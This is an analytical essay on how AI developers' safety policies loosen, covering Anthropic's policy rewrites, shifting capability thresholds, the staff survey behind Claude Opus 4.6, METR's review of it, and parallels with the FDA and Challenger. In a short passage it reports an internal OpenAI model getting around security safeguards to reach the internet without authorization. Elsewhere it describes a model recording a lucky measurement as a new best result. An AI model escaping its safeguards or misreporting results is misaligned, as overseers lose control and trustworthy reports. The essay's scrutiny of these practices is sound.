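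Besides its ambiguous test results, Anthropic cited slow government action and RAND's view that the highest security level, Level 5, was "currently not possible". These are reasons to think that a strict rule would be costly and hard to follow, but they do not show that the models were safer than Anthropic had believed.

In exchange, the company added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic met two of these goals by early April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a harder one in October, almost three months early, by building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set that goal. However, the company still chooses the goals and grades itself, and missing one does not delay a release.

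### A threshold that moved

The threshold for AI research changed more than any other. It exists because a model that speeds up AI research could help build a more capable successor, which would speed up the research further. The 2025 policy had two such thresholds, and a model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely. Anthropic then had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

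On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold. The remaining threshold applied to models that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, which had been Anthropic's working definition of the higher threshold. A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would have crossed the entry-level threshold but might be well short of the remaining one.

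By version 3.4, there were two ways to cross the threshold. The first was for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly came largely from automated research and seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain, because two years of progress (9 × 9) would happen in one.

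The July revision also excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI, but AI kept it at ninefold. By Anthropic's measure, AI has doubled the pace, since two years of threefold progress also make ninefold. The threshold is still not crossed, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and AI could keep offsetting a slowdown without any acceleration. That is a sensible way to define runaway progress, but it leaves out a situation in which people already depend heavily on AI for AI research.

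Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold just as it became hard to rule out that its models had crossed it, so the timing looks like erosion. The practical loss was smaller than it seems. Crossing the threshold would have required a written argument rather than a pause, and Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise did not depend on the doubtful measurement behind the threshold, though GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to making the full affirmative case.

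Anthropic soon reported that it had met even the looser threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing for the company's stock-market listing, in which Anthropic said it had determined this based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said that this model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

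Anthropic did not change its threshold again to avoid admitting that its models had dangerous abilities. This fits an argument Karnofsky had made for the rewrite. He had felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that its models lacked such abilities, because admitting to them could have forced it to stop. Under version 3.4, the consequences are much milder. The company must get an outside review if it removes important material from its Risk Report, and it must delay only in certain competitive situations. The rewrite probably made the assessment more honest because less now depends on the result.

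### The competitive argument

Anthropic's main justification for version 3.0 is that a single company cannot make the world safe by holding itself to a strict rule. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer with a strict test bears the cost of its false rejections alone.
2. Its rivals do not adopt equally strict tests.
3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
4. The world ends up less safe than if the strict developer had kept going.

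Slowing down for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but recent events suggest that the disadvantage can be modest. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not begin the main training of its next model until January at the earliest. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety hurts them competitively (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading is weak evidence, because investors may have liked something else in the announcement, but they evidently did not expect a disaster. A delay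 of a year or more would be a much harder test of whether the disadvantage stays modest.

Rivals are more likely to copy safety measures that let them keep selling their products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies added similar classifiers for biological weapons. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that recruiting can encourage this, because companies almost always become more interested in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down say it made them prefer Anthropic. A pause would stop a company from selling its product, and Karnofsky expects rivals to exploit one rather than join it.

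In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Two delays later that year complicate his view. In September, OpenAI put off training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Anthropic's delay followed two months later and, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. No law required either delay. This does not prove that one company was following the other, and both delays may turn out to be short. Karnofsky may still be right, since neither company has said that its written policy required the delay.

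Careless developers set the pace only if they are close enough to take the lead. A company that is six months ahead can pause for six weeks and stay in front, slowing progress in the most advanced models, but one that is only a month ahead would lose its lead. Anthropic accepts this in version 3.4, which promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The company also concedes that the situation it fears, in which careless developers overtake a careful one that stops, "has not yet arisen".

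The last step needs the strongest assumption. Suppose two careless developers each add 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careful one adds 1 point. If the careful developer stops, the total falls by 1 point unless the other two become riskier. It rises only if they each become more than half a point riskier, perhaps because nobody is developing safeguards for them to copy or because they race to win the careful developer's customers. Nobody has measured this influence, though the spread of classifiers suggests that it exists. But a strong competitor can also make its rivals hurry, in which case its absence would make them safer.

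In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a company racing to build the most powerful AI in order to lead on safety draws others into racing on both capability and safety, which is a bad bargain if even the leader's safety practices are inadequate. Dario Amodei agrees that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is not in first place can still influence others, though less strongly. If so, a careful developer that slips to second place loses only part of its influence.

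So the argument is sound for a long pause by a company with close rivals, but much weaker for a short pause by the leader. It justifies making some commitments conditional on what competitors do. It does not alone show which conditions are right, or that a developer should never promise unconditionally to stop.

### Supporters and critics of the rewrite

Karnofsky argues for version 3.0 less because of competition than because he objects to the old policy's unachievable requirements. He also wanted the change to come early. He thinks that if Anthropic had waited until the last moment and then used its exception, rivals would have concluded that a company can scrap safety commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

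GovAI first reacted unfavorably to the change but came to support it with reservations. It considered three choices for Anthropic if the company could not meet its own requirements. Anthropic could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the last option because it thought an honest statement was better than a commitment nobody would honor. But it expects that dropping the promise will make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and it worries that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

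GovAI's choice assumes that Anthropic could not have kept a narrower promise, such as one to pause for a fixed period or to pause if particular safeguards fell below their present level. GovAI itself suggests that Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that abandoning the promise openly was better than silently breaking it later, but he objects that people had relied on it. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gained support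 and recruits from that impression and should accept the resulting loss of trust.

He also thinks the competitive argument is too easy to use. Under the 2024 exception, a rival had to reach a threshold first, or be about to, and Anthropic's own contribution to the danger had to be small. Now Anthropic may cross it first. Almost any developer can point to a less careful one, so if all of them reason this way, none will stop. This is a serious objection to the argument as a general rule, although in version 3.4 Anthropic limits its use of the argument by promising a delay when it is clearly ahead.

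Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from October 2026, read the company's prospectus to mean that it would not slow down alone. The delay announced a month later counts against that reading, but six weeks is too short to settle whether Anthropic would make the longer, costly pause he described.

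Distrust had spread well beyond Anthropic's usual critics by then. On November 18, the day before the company went public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development.

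The word "quietly" fits the May 2025 footnote better than the 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The statement is a single paragraph and does not examine individual changes, so it is weak evidence about whether they were justified. It is better evidence that they damaged trust in Anthropic. People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy no longer believed the company's description of itself, and its next promise will be less credible as a result.

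### What rivals' policies allow

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, have rules that depend on their competitors. The relevant clauses are in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Policy | What the clause allows or requires | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival |
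| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May make adoption of its safety measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No specific trigger or minimum |
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | May lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, or until it matches competitors that all have strong safety measures | Clear or strong evidence about the competitors |

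OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions. It requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival that triggered it, which keeps OpenAI from becoming as lax as the least careful developer but does not prevent a slower decline. If a rival's safeguards stop 40% of attacks and OpenAI's stop 90%, the clause might let OpenAI drop to 50%, and a third company with the same rule could then drop to just above 40%. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether its own change meets that condition.

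Google's clause gives the reason for such conditions but doesn't explain how they would work. It describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. This applies to security against theft, since a thief can target the company with the weakest security, but it applies less to a filter that keeps a company's own customers from getting help with a weapon, which is useful as long as the rival's model is less capable or harder to get.

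The clauses also differ when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which is the usual situation. OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place until the company has confirmed that a rival lacks them. Under Anthropic's current policy, the stronger commitment applies only once there is clear evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information. Anthropic has therefore changed the burden of proof as well as the safeguards, so that uncertainty favors continuing, whereas under OpenAI's rule it favors caution.

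### Loosening without competitors

Competition cannot be the only cause of loosening, because drug regulators loosen their standards too. The FDA does not sell drugs, and a company it refuses cannot get permission from another regulator to sell in the United States. Yet the evidence behind FDA approvals has become thinner in one respect. In 2020 Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that the share of newly approved uses supported by at least two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to show that a drug works, fell from about 81% in 1995–1997 to about 53% in 2015–2017.

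The written rule had changed early in this period, when Congress confirmed in 1997 that the FDA could accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body. The FDA then moved well away from its two-trial default in practice, and the 2026 change brought the default closer to what the agency was already doing. The mix of drugs had also shifted toward treatments for cancers and rare diseases, for which a second trial may be slow, or hard to justify once the first has shown a large benefit.

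Suppose 100 drugs come up for approval, half of them work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug. If the FDA requires two successful trials, an average of 32 good drugs and 0.03 useless ones pass. If it requires one, 40 good drugs and 1.25 useless ones pass. The looser rule approves 8 more good drugs and about 1.2 more useless ones, so it is better unless approving a useless drug is more than about 6.6 times as bad as rejecting a good one. The main medical estimates of that ratio are below 5, so on these assumptions one trial is enough.

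The answer changes if most of the drugs are useless. With only 10 good drugs among the 100, dropping the second trial lets through 1.6 more good drugs and 2.2 more useless ones. Dropping it is then worthwhile only if rejecting a good drug is a worse mistake than approving a useless one. Confirmatory evidence matters most in this case, because it can screen out drugs that were never likely to work. How well the new default works will depend on how much confirmatory evidence the FDA demands.

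By the three questions above, the FDA's change looks more like correction than Anthropic's security change does. It applies to drugs in general and did not rescue one product that was about to fail. The agency requires other evidence in place of the second trial, and it published a draft for outsiders to comment on. It also had decades of experience with approvals based on one trial. But patients, drug companies and politicians press the FDA for faster approvals, so it can still erode its rules even without market rivals, although it does not earn money from sales of the drugs it approves.

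### Loosening on purpose

A rule that loosens over time may even be the best one to choose from the start. The economist Andrew McClellan showed this in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (2022), a mathematical model of a regulator and an applicant. The applicant pays for the testing and wants approval whether or not its product is good. The regulator wants to approve only good products but can't force the applicant to keep testing. Both see the results as they come in. If the results are discouraging and the threshold is high, the applicant gives up, even though more testing might have shown that the product was good.

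In McClellan's model, the best approval threshold falls over time. Suppose approval is worth $100 million to a company, the next trial costs $12 million, and the regulator will approve the drug if the evidence makes it at least 95% likely to work. After poor early results, the company has only a 10% chance of reaching that level. Continuing is worth an expected $10 million, less than the trial costs, so the company stops. If lowering the threshold to 92% raises the company's chance to 15%, continuing is worth $15 million and the company runs the trial. The regulator learns more about the drug but accepts a risk of up to 8%, instead of 5%, that it is useless.

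The regulator starts above 92% because a company with better early results would continue anyway, and the higher threshold makes it produce stronger evidence. The regulator lowers the threshold only when the company would otherwise quit. Two drugs with identical evidence today can therefore face different thresholds if one of them was nearly abandoned earlier. In the model, this policy keeps a promising drug in testing at the least loss to the regulator, but it looks unfair, and an outsider who saw only the lowered threshold might suspect favoritism.

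The result depends on the regulator committing to the whole plan in advance. If it decided case by case, every applicant would have a reason to threaten to quit. The result also requires the regulator and the applicant to be separate parties. An AI developer that tests its own models is both, so when it cites its costs as a reason to lower the threshold, there is no separate regulator to resist. In the model, the concession is worthwhile because it leads to extra testing. A developer that lowers its threshold to release sooner doesn't get that benefit.

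The 2024 exception for competitors came closer to a planned loosening than Anthropic's other changes did. It named in advance the event that would allow weaker safeguards and what the company would owe the public in return. Version 3.0 loosened the policy without invoking that exception.

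## Reinterpretation: the same rule, read more loosely

A company can loosen a rule without rewriting it if its people become less strict about what counts as meeting the rule. Outsiders then have no revised text to compare with the original and no entry in the company's list of changes, so they can detect the loosening only by looking at how the company reached a particular finding.

The risk is greatest when an adverse finding would have serious consequences and the evidence is ambiguous. Take a rule that counts missing a danger as 19 times as bad as stopping a safe model, so that assessors should treat a model as dangerous once they see a 5% chance that it is. Suppose the assessors work for the developer and feel that stopping the model is four times as bad as missing the danger. By the same formula, they will want an 80% chance of danger before they act. For any model whose chance of being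 dangerous is between 5% and 80%, they will reach the opposite verdict from the one the rule was meant to produce.

This can happen even when assessors are honest. They make many small decisions, such as which tests to count, whose opinion to ask and whether an odd result needs a second look. Suppose a neutral reading of the evidence gives a 25% chance that a model is over the threshold. Five decisions that each cut the odds by a third reduce that chance to about 4%, which is low enough to pass, and the assessors could defend each decision on its own.

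Psychologists have seen the same tendency when much less was at stake. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper that never changed color. They told some students that an unchanged strip meant a health problem, and others that it meant good health. The first group waited longer before accepting the result and was more likely to repeat the test.

Karnofsky reported an "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic on judgments about both its safeguards and its models' abilities, but he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. His report of the pressure is fairly credible because it embarrassed his employer, although it also supported the rewrite he was defending. His assurance that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence, since people under pressure are poor judges of whether it has swayed them.

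### The survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shortly before replacing its old policy. The company had to rule out that the model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job.

Anthropic had built automated tests for this purpose, with threshold scores below which it could comfortably rule the ability out. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of these thresholds. In one test, which asks a model to make a piece of code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental tools. The threshold was 300-fold, which represented 40 hours of expert work. On a set of small research projects, it scored 0.613 against a threshold of 0.6. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling the ability out.

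Beating the tests did not settle whether the model could do the job, because a researcher also has to manage vague projects that last for weeks. Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

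Several of those last five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Its final count was zero out of 16.

Checking only the answers that point toward danger can bias a count even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 people think a model qualifies and 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Six people will then answer yes, three of them by mistake. If the company questions only those six, it corrects the three mistaken yeses but misses the person who answered no by mistake, so it counts three believers instead of four. Checking some of the no answers as well would reduce the bias.

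The choice of people also affected the result. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but Anthropic included staff from general research and maintenance in this one because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would change its finding, though it expected a model over the threshold to get many, from most parts of the company.

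The written rule still required a rule-out, but the rule-out now rested on a set of opinions with no fixed cutoff instead of a test score with one. Anthropic was open about this, publishing the first answers as well as the final count and calling the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also published the sabotage risk report it had promised, and the model already had the security that crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic therefore did most of what a strict reading required, even though it found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

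This also makes it unlikely that fear of a pause explains the survey's faults. The pressure Karnofsky described came from two other thresholds that could have forced the company to stop, one for help to state weapons programs and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Haste is a more likely cause. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the testing software and analyze results "under time pressure".

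### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the survey to support the broader conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, which had access to the survey questions and other unpublished material, found the evidence inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

One of METR's main objections was to the answers staff could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 had put it at 30%, Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. By the cost-ratio rule, a 30% chance of danger is acceptable only if a false acceptance is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false rejection. METR recommended adding an option for a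 chance below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also doubts that staff can judge this kind of question well, however the survey phrases it. In a trial it published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. This suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff could also be far off in either direction. It is not evidence that they underrated Opus 4.6, because the developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

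METR thought the survey's framing might have nudged people toward reassuring answers. Its title referred to the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule out, and respondents read at the start that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing, the follow-up conversations and the small sample minor issues. It had no reason to think the conversations had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it had seen only summaries of what was said.

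METR (2026) found that Anthropic had also miscounted one of the five, recording a no for someone who had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". After the follow-ups, 15 people had actually put the chance below 50% and one had given no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully replace a researcher, and AI could speed up research enormously without doing so. METR gives the example of a company whose AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people only choose the direction.

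If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. Anthropic's finding was probably right, but Anthropic based it on evidence that METR considered too weak.

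Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, a power METR wants to end, but it removed nothing. Because Anthropic could have used the veto to block criticism, the veto is a stronger reason to doubt a favorable review than this critical one.

### What replaced the survey

The survey soon became less important. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, one of 18 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, according to published notes on its system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic now relied mainly on its own daily use of the model as evidence. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News user andsoitis, the company wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, but that it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. It admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to show to others.

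Daily use by a whole company provides far more information than 16 ticked boxes, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic did publish examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model ran about 160 experiments with identical code and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best result, according to *Section 2* of the same notes.

Anthropic also began to track a single index that combines many benchmarks. With Mythos Preview, the index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the start of the new trend. The threshold then in force concerned AI compressing two years of progress into one, and the estimates ranged from just under a doubling to well over it. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research rather than to AI, so its finding depended on a judgment about causes, which is even harder to check than the speed.

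By August the company had a test with a stated threshold, CoBench, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes. A model must find the root cause of real problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. The best internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. An outsider can at least see how close a model is to that figure, although Anthropic chose both the problems and the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was nevertheless less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

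The same article gives an example of a stricter reading. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the evidence, also inconclusive in this case, left it unable to rule out critical hacking abilities.

### A line that moved between models

Anthropic reinterpreted a biology test more quietly. Experts with doctorates write a plan for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without the model's help, and graders count the critical failures out of 18. Fewer failures mean a more dangerous model. Anthropic had previously set an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. The Opus 4.6 system card lowered that threshold to 1.8, so a model would now trigger the warning only if it helped people write nearly flawless plans.

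| Model | Average critical failures | Below the old line of 4.5? | Below the new line of 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | Yes | No |

The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, but the next major model scored between the two thresholds. Anthropic said that, after further analysis and expert advice, it thought the lower threshold better represented the obstacles to turning a plan into laboratory work. That is plausible, since a single critical failure can ruin a project. But a capable team can find and fix some of its mistakes, so a plan with four failures is not necessarily harmless. The time allowed also varied from two to four days among the first three trials, which makes small differences between models unreliable. The company's policy never included the threshold,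 so its wording did not reveal any of this.

### The night before Challenger

The best-known case of assessors reversing a burden of proof is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings between the boosters' segments too stiff to seal the joints. They wanted to wait until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, but expected them to be about 29°F (−2°C) at launch.

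NASA's procedures required contractors to show that their equipment was ready to fly. That night, NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence instead. Hot gas had leaked past a ring on the 53°F flight, but also on a 75°F flight, so the engineers could not prove that cold was to blame. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. One of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then approved the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

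Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that they had to prove the launch unsafe rather than safe, as was usual. Lund gave a similar account. The evidence was also less ambiguous than it had seemed, because the discussion had focused on flights with damaged rings. The commission also looked at flights without ring damage, and found that heat had damaged the rings on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300.

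The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the mistake had begun years earlier. The design was meant to keep hot gas from ever reaching the O-rings. When gas damaged one in 1981, engineers studied the damage, concluded that it was tolerable and approved the next flight. Each time they found worse damage, they repeated the process and widened the range they considered normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, nobody knowingly broke a safety rule, and engineers and managers followed the procedures for accepting a risk.

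Gas had burned a third of the way through a part of the ring, and the ring would fail only if that part burned through completely. NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that a safety factor is spare strength in something that works as designed. These rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the officials had applied a reassuring term to evidence of a fault.

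Vaughan also disputed that NASA had reversed its usual standards that night. She argued that its managers always demanded hard data and that the engineers' presentation contained inconsistencies. But if a rule places the burden of proof on those who want to launch, weak data should count against launching. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again found that NASA had come to accept a known fault, in this case foam striking the spacecraft, and that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe. A British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft criticized a similar assumption of safety.

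Later critics thought Vaughan had made the disaster look too innocent. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1999 that an explanation based on culture leaves out power, since managers overruled engineers who had told them about the danger. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe, so he at least had not come to see the damage as normal. Vaughan's account better explains the years in which almost everyone accepted the damage, while Perrow's better explains the final night, when the engineers objected and were overruled.

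A record of success can also make a loose reading seem reasonable. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one, but a system with a 10% chance of failing on each flight would complete 24 flights without a failure about 8% of the time. METR had sounder reasons to cite Opus 4.6's months of public use without harm, because it was looking for an ability that many users would have noticed. Those months would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare failure.

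The comparison with Anthropic has limits. Thiokol's engineers clearly opposed the launch, but the most senior NASA officials responsible for it never heard about their objections. At Anthropic, five people gave worrying answers on a form, and the company published that fact.

### One security standard, two readings

Some rules are so badly written that people have to choose how to read them. Anthropic's October 2024 security standard for ASL-3 required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its models' weights. It listed employees among these attackers but did not specify how skilled they could be before the company was no longer required to be able to stop them.

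This allowed the two readings that Karnofsky described. A reading that included sophisticated insiders would have delayed the company over a protection it could not build, while one that excluded them might have required almost nothing new. While both readings were in use, a statement that Anthropic met the standard could have been based on either.

People who write a standard with a deadline presumably mean something achievable, which supports the looser reading. But a company could use that argument to soften any requirement it finds difficult, so the rule's purpose is a better guide. This standard was meant to keep a model that might help novices make weapons from getting out, whoever leaked it. That supports requiring at least some protection against skilled employees, even if complete protection was impossible.

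Anthropic settled the question in May 2025 by writing a wider exclusion for insiders into the policy. The timing may have been doubtful, but the amendment let outsiders see which employees the standard did not cover, which a private understanding among the staff would not have done.

### When a loose reading is a repair

A loose reading is more likely to be a repair if the assessors choose it before they see the result and would keep it even if it counted against them. It should also still serve the rule's purpose. NASA's safety factor did not, because it treated damage as a sign of strength. Anthropic had a better reason to look beyond its saturated tests, which had never measured a researcher's whole job, but the replacement could not show that the chance of danger was low. The new threshold in the virology trial had a reasonable explanation, but Anthropic set it partway through a series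 of increasingly capable models.

In 2024, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman suggested checking a policy's wording by imagining that another developer adopts it and puts someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy would still make that developer behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious. The 2024 security standard would not pass, because a skeptic could choose the easier reading and announce that the company had complied.

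Mowshowitz expects AI companies to find a way around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it falls short of the threshold. He would rather they honored a threshold even when it seems not to apply, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions.

His approach would cause more false rejections, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. Suppose 100 models trip a rule, of which 90 are harmless and 10 are dangerous. If assessors may read the rule loosely, they clear 80 of the harmless models but also 2 of the dangerous ones. The loose reading is then better only if a false acceptance is less than 40 times as bad as a false rejection. If pressure led assessors to clear four dangerous models instead of two, that limit would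 fall to 20.

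## Gaming: passing without being safer

The assessors at Anthropic and NASA made a test easier to pass by changing how they read the evidence. An applicant facing strict assessors can get the same result by changing the evidence itself, or the system that produces it. Such gaming is a particular worry for tests that favor rejection, because if everyone with a dangerous system could game a strict test, those systems would pass and honest applicants would bear all the false rejections.

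Applicants also change their systems for good reasons. If a developer learns from a test that its model helps people make weapons, and then trains the model to refuse, the test has worked as intended. Testing a system in conditions the applicant did not prepare for helps distinguish this kind of improvement from gaming. Suppose a model refuses 70% of dangerous requests, both on a test and on new requests. The developer trains it on the test's own questions, after which it refuses 98% of the requests on the test and 75% of new ones. Only 5 points of the 28-point gain on the test are real improvement. Many cases probably mix gaming and real improvement in this way, and a developer can mistake the whole gain for progress in good faith.

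Applicants can game a test by choosing which evidence to show. They might run several analyses and report the one that passes, or write a safety argument backward from the conclusion they want. They can tune the system to the test, as Volkswagen did with about 11 million diesel cars whose software cut emissions only when it detected laboratory conditions. They can also hire a lenient tester, run the test themselves or set their own pass mark.

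### How a strict test keeps bad applicants away

How many bad systems pass a strict test depends partly on how many are submitted. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) models a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and must pay for a trial to seek approval. In the model, a company with a useless product doesn't seek approval if it expects to lose money on the trial.

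*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing and a working drug has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to get back 5% of that, or $5 million, and so loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to get back $50 million and so gains $40 million on average.

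| Value of approval | Cut-off | Expected profit, useless drug | Expected profit, working drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | −$5 million | $70 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $40 million | $790 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | −$5 million | about $454 million |

In the last row, a stricter cut-off restores the deterrent. With a trial of the same size, a working drug's chance of passing falls from 80% to about 46% (calculated using a normal distribution), but its maker still has a strong incentive to apply.

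Suppose there are 2,000 useless drugs and 100 working ones, and approval is worth $1 billion. At the 5% cut-off, every company applies, and the regulator approves 100 useless drugs and 80 working ones. Bates and colleagues use the same proportions and find that 56% of approved drugs would be useless. At 0.5%, the regulator would approve 10 useless drugs and 46 working ones if every company still applied. But the companies with useless drugs don't apply, so it approves only the 46 working ones.

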